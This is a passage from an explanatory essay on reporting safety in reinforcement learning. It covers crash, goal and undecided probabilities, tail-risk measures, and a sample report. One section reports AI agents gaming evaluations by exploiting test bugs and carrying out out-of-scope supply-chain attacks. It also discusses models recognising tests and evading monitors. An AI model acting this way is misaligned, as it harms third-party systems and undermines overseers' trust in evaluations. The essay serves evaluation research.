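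Suppose the utility u depends only on time, falling from 1 for no delay to 0 for an endless delay. A run that never reaches the goal counts as an endless delay, so its utility is 0. Policy A then scores at least 0.95K, even if it is extremely slow, and policy B scores at most 0.90(K + 1), so A always scores higher if K is above 18. With a smaller K, B can score higher by being faster, but crashing less often doesn't raise its score unless crashes carry a separate penalty.

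GUBS can also rank the slow policy, which succeeds in 99% of runs, above the fast one, which succeeds in 90%. Discounting wrongly ranked the fast one higher. If u is the discounted value of a goal reward of 1 at γ = 0.99, the slow policy scores higher under GUBS once K is above about 1.4. A moderate K can therefore keep a preference for speed without letting it outweigh a large difference in success rate.

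### Pareto fronts

A Pareto front removes a policy if another policy is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one, and it keeps the rest. This requires a list of measures but no weights or limits. If the measures are goal and crash probability, the front keeps both A and B, because each is better on one of them. Someone still has to choose among the policies that remain.

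D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of whether to write a research paper, where the measures are recognition and effort. The strategies at the corners of the front are not writing the paper, writing it and posting it online, and resubmitting it to a conference each year until it is accepted. Random mixtures of these three strategies fill the rest of the front.

Their method finds such fronts by simulation. It estimates every measure for many randomly chosen policies and draws a box around each policy's estimates to show their error. The least favourable corners of the boxes outline results that are achievable with the stated confidence. The method can't show in finite time that nothing better exists, because it may never have tried the best policies. Similarly, if a front contains only ten trained networks, an eleventh could beat them all.

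The boxes must all hold at once, like the cells of a crash map, so D'Argenio and colleagues divide the permitted error probability among all the policies and measures.

### The average of the worst runs

Conditional value-at-risk is the average return over a chosen share of the worst runs, so it gives bad runs more weight than the ordinary mean does. The worst 5% of A's runs are all crashes and average −50, while B's worst 5% average −10, so B ranks higher. Someone has to choose the reward and the share of runs to average, and changing either can change the ranking.

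At 10%, the order changes. A's worst 10% of runs are half crashes and half successes, with an average of 25, while B's include no successes and average −5. The two policies tie at 7%. They also tie at 1% or below, because the worst runs of both are all crashes.

B has the lower average return over the worst 10% of runs because of its undecided runs, so a wider tail doesn't simply measure safety. The tail average also depends on how the reward weights each outcome. With a crash penalty of 200 instead of 50, B is ahead at every tail share above 1%.

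## What a report on a trained policy should contain

A reader needs a published policy's goal and crash probabilities to apply any of these rules to it, but papers often give neither. Reinforcement learning papers usually report the mean return, averaged over several training runs that differ only in their random seed.

### What papers report now

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018) did much to draw attention to seeds. Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed so much that they looked like results from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores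 and averages the rest. These reforms made mean scores more reliable, but they didn't add the probability of a crash to reports.

The interquartile mean is also a poor summary of crash rates, because it drops the most dangerous policies. The five seeds in the earlier example had crash probabilities of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 14%. Their plain mean is 4%, but their interquartile mean, which here leaves out the lowest and highest values, is 1.7%.

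Papers on safe reinforcement learning usually also report the mean cost per episode. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, compares methods on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark and bolds the one with the highest interquartile mean return among those with a mean cost of at most 25.

A policy's mean cost can be within the safety limit even when its worst episodes far exceed it. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each and averaged the cost of the worst ten. On a task where a robot drives to a target among hazards, CPO had a mean cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. Those episodes account for nearly three quarters of the total cost, and the other 90% average less than 6. The average cost of the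 worst tenth exceeded the limit in all nine combinations of algorithm and task that they tested.

On two locomotion tasks, however, several methods brought the worst tenth within the limit without losing much return. So a safer policy may be available, but someone who sees only mean costs can't tell when to look for one.

No one appears to have published a count of how often papers report the probability of a violation. Some report quantities with similar names. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses "violation rate" for the share of training episodes that breach the constraints. *CSPO* (2026) uses "violation frequency" for the share of training epochs whose mean cost exceeds the limit, ignoring the first 30% of training. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the percentage of policies late in training whose estimated safety measure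 meets the constraint. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) counts all violations during training, and *CRAX* (2026) adds up the cost above the limit.

These figures matter when training happens on a real robot, but none of them is the probability that the finished policy does something unsafe. Suppose that throughout training, one episode in five has a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0. The mean cost is 20, which is below a limit of 25, so the violation frequency as *CSPO* defines it is 0, although 20% of episodes exceed the limit.

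Driving research often uses a composite score, such as the CARLA driving score. A hypothetical version could take the percentage of the route completed and multiply it by 0.6 for each collision. A car that finishes every route but collides once on half of them would average 80, and so would a car that never collides but always stops 80% of the way along. Jaeger and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by publishing collision figures next to the score. The common figure in robotics is a success rate, which is ambiguous in the same way.

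### The minimum report

A report should first state the true objective in words, and then the training reward. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and any shaping reward separately, and reporting the return under each. They also ask for the termination conditions, the discount factor and the duration of a time step. The duration is easy to forget, but without it readers can't tell how much the discount factor reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward one minute away keeps 55% of its value if a step lasts a second, but only 0.2% if a step lasts a tenth of a second.

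The report should next give the goal, unsafe and undecided probabilities, along with the number of runs, the step limit and a definition of "unsafe". Raw counts are better than percentages alone because readers can compute confidence intervals from them. The report should include all three outcomes because a policy can have a low unsafe probability without ever reaching the goal, for example by keeping a car parked.

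Results by start region show weaknesses that an average hides, and they let a reader recalculate the average for a different mix of starts. The tester should choose the regions before the runs. If someone divides a map into 50 regions afterwards and reports the worst, that region will have been selected partly by chance and needs a fresh set of runs.

A report also has to explain how the final policy was chosen. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this well. For each of ten seeds, it chose one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) using ten-episode evaluations, then tested that checkpoint on 1,000 episodes. Ten episodes are too few to reveal rare crashes, but the 1,000 later ones measure the chosen policy fairly. The paper gives the share of safe episodes across all 10,000 and the lowest share for any seed. Both are useful because an overall share of 99% could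 come from ten policies at 99%, or from nine at 100% and one at 90%.

Finally, the report should state the model and its assumed noise, and include at least one result under a different assumption. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a low crash probability depends on the roads being dry.

The sample report below applies this to policies A and B from the opening example, using invented numbers. Each policy starts 800 runs on the open track and 200 in a hairpin bend. Brackets show 95% intervals.

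| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reach the goal within 100 steps, with at most 3% crashes | Same |
| Training reward | +100 for the goal, −50 for a crash, γ = 0.99, no shaping | Same |
| Goal | 950 of 1,000 (93.5–96.3%) | 900 of 1,000 (88.0–91.8%) |
| Crash | 50 of 1,000 (3.7–6.5%) | 10 of 1,000 (0.5–1.8%) |
| Undecided at 100 steps | 0 of 1,000 (0–0.4%) | 90 of 1,000 (7.3–10.9%) |
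| Mean undiscounted return | 92.5 (86.1–98.9) | 89.5 (83.1–94.3) |
| Mean discounted return | 62.1 (57.1–68.2) | 57.4 (52.5–62.1) |
| Goal from the hairpin | 155 of 200 (71.1–83.1%) | 110 of 200 (47.8–62.0%) |
| Crash from the hairpin | 45 of 200 (16.9–28.9%) | 8 of 200 (1.7–7.7%) |
| Selection | Best mean return of five seeds, on 100 separate runs each | Same |
| Model | Racetrack, acceleration fails with probability 0.1 | Same |
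| Crash if acceleration fails with probability 0.2 | 110 of 1,000 (9.1–13.1%) | 20 of 1,000 (1.2–3.1%) |

(For the discounted returns, A reaches the goal at step 40 and B at step 45, and both crash at step 20.)

Only B meets the crash limit over all starts. From the hairpin, however, B gets stuck in 82 of its 200 runs, and its crash probability there could be above or below 3%. An operator whose cars often start in the hairpin would need more runs before accepting B, and perhaps a higher step limit to see what the stuck cars do next. A slipperier road doesn't change the order of the two policies, but B may then exceed the limit.

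### Cheating and out-of-scope attacks by AI agents

How to count a run also matters for AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks on a computer. METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids.

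| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The standard method resembles "not unsafe until goal", with cheating as the unsafe state. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains much of the very wide interval. METR was right to publish all three figures, because the choice between them changes the result by a factor of more than 20. Reporting the share of runs with cheating would also help.

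The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported unsafe behaviour as a share of runs. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult security exercises in a simulation and recorded whether they attacked software outside the exercise without being asked. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

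Astra is also the more capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs in a separate AISI test on a simulated company network, while Sol never succeeded. The two tests used different tasks, so this isn't a strict reversal like that of A and B. But a buyer who saw only the success rates would not learn about the attacks.

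Capability may explain part of the difference. AISI counts an attack only if the model completes it, and some runs reached the 200-turn limit with the model stuck at an earlier stage. Souly and colleagues therefore treat the rates as lower bounds. A low rate can reflect inability as well as restraint. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear trend between capability and attempted cheating across developers, so the result for Astra and Sol doesn't establish a general rule.

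The conditions of the attack test matter as much as the start distribution does for a car. The researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. On the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%), compared with 29.2% overall. When the researchers added one sentence to those scenarios stating that anything not listed was out of scope, Astra completed an attack in 4 of 49 runs (8%). If those 49 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 2% to 20%, but each scenario supplied up to five of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Astra also sometimes identified parts of its environment as simulated, and the researchers don't know how much this affected its behaviour.

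### Tasks without a model or agreed unsafe states

Many tasks have no formal model, but estimating the three probabilities requires only repeated runs and a way to recognise each outcome. If there is no simulator either, an operator can publish the number of real trips, the conditions and the number of crashes.

A safety probability is harder to report when nobody has agreed on what is unsafe. In that case, safety engineers start from possible harms. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) use the example of a delivery vehicle that has to reach its destination before its energy runs out. In their hazard analysis, they find that about 20 time steps in the unsafe zones can put the cargo at substantial risk. They then write requirements that a tester can check, such as a probability of at least 0.6 of arriving with energy left.

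Their collision requirement shows how easy it is to get such a statement wrong. They wrote that the vehicle will not collide "with probability of 0.1", which, read literally, would allow it to collide in 90% of missions. They presumably mean a collision probability of at most 0.1, which can be written unambiguously as P(◇ collision) ≤ 0.1. The requirement to spend at most 20 steps in the unsafe zones has no probability attached, so a strict reader would apply it to every mission.

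When people disagree about a threshold, a tester can score the same runs at several. For the delivery vehicle, the report could give the shares of missions with more than 10, 20 and 40 steps in the unsafe zones. For agents, it could give the share of runs that broke an explicit rule and, separately, the share that reviewers merely found suspicious.

A report that uses an automatic monitor should state the monitor's error rate. AISI uses a language model to detect cheating, and describes the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If a monitor detects 80% of cheating runs and never raises a false alarm, and it flags 20% of all runs, then 25% of all runs involved cheating.

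### The cost of the runs

Reporting these probabilities often takes almost no extra work. Anyone who has computed a mean cost from 100 episodes can count how many of them exceeded the limit. In simulation, running more episodes also takes little compute compared with training. The methods in *CRAX* train for 500 million steps, and 1,000 test episodes of 1,000 steps each would add 0.2% to that.

Runs by AI agents can be much more expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra's median cost in the network test was $429 per success and its median duration was 42.6 hours. At that price, 1,000 runs would cost over $400,000. A tester who can afford only a dozen runs can still publish the counts with an interval. For 11 successes in 11 runs, the 95% interval for the success probability is 72% to 100%, which is wide but still distinguishes Astra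 from a model that never succeeds.

An infrastructure problem stopped AISI's twelfth Astra run early, and the institute reported that run separately. Leaving it out of the success rate is reasonable if the problem was unrelated to the model. Policy B's undecided runs are different because B itself got stuck. A setup error also started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, so the success rate applies only to that starting position.

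AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves runs, but early stopping makes ordinary intervals unreliable, so the tester should publish the stopping rule and use an interval that accounts for it.

### When a safety figure becomes a target

Once comparisons between policies include crash probability, designers have a reason to lower it by any means. The easiest is to make the car stop in uncertain situations, which turns crashes into undecided runs. Publishing all three probabilities reveals this. A designer could also train on the test's start states until the car handles those and little else. Testing on new start states, withheld from the designers until the policy is final, makes this harder. In Imrie and colleagues' framework, an independent team writes the verification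 plan, while the developers keep a separate plan for their own tests.

Withholding the safety figures would give designers less reason to reduce crashes, and it would not solve the problem, because mean return is already a target with the same weakness.

Language models are also harder to evaluate because they may recognise a test. METR warns that it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A developer can still report the number of runs without a failure, together with the share in which the model appeared to suspect a test and the share of deliberately planted failures that the monitor caught.
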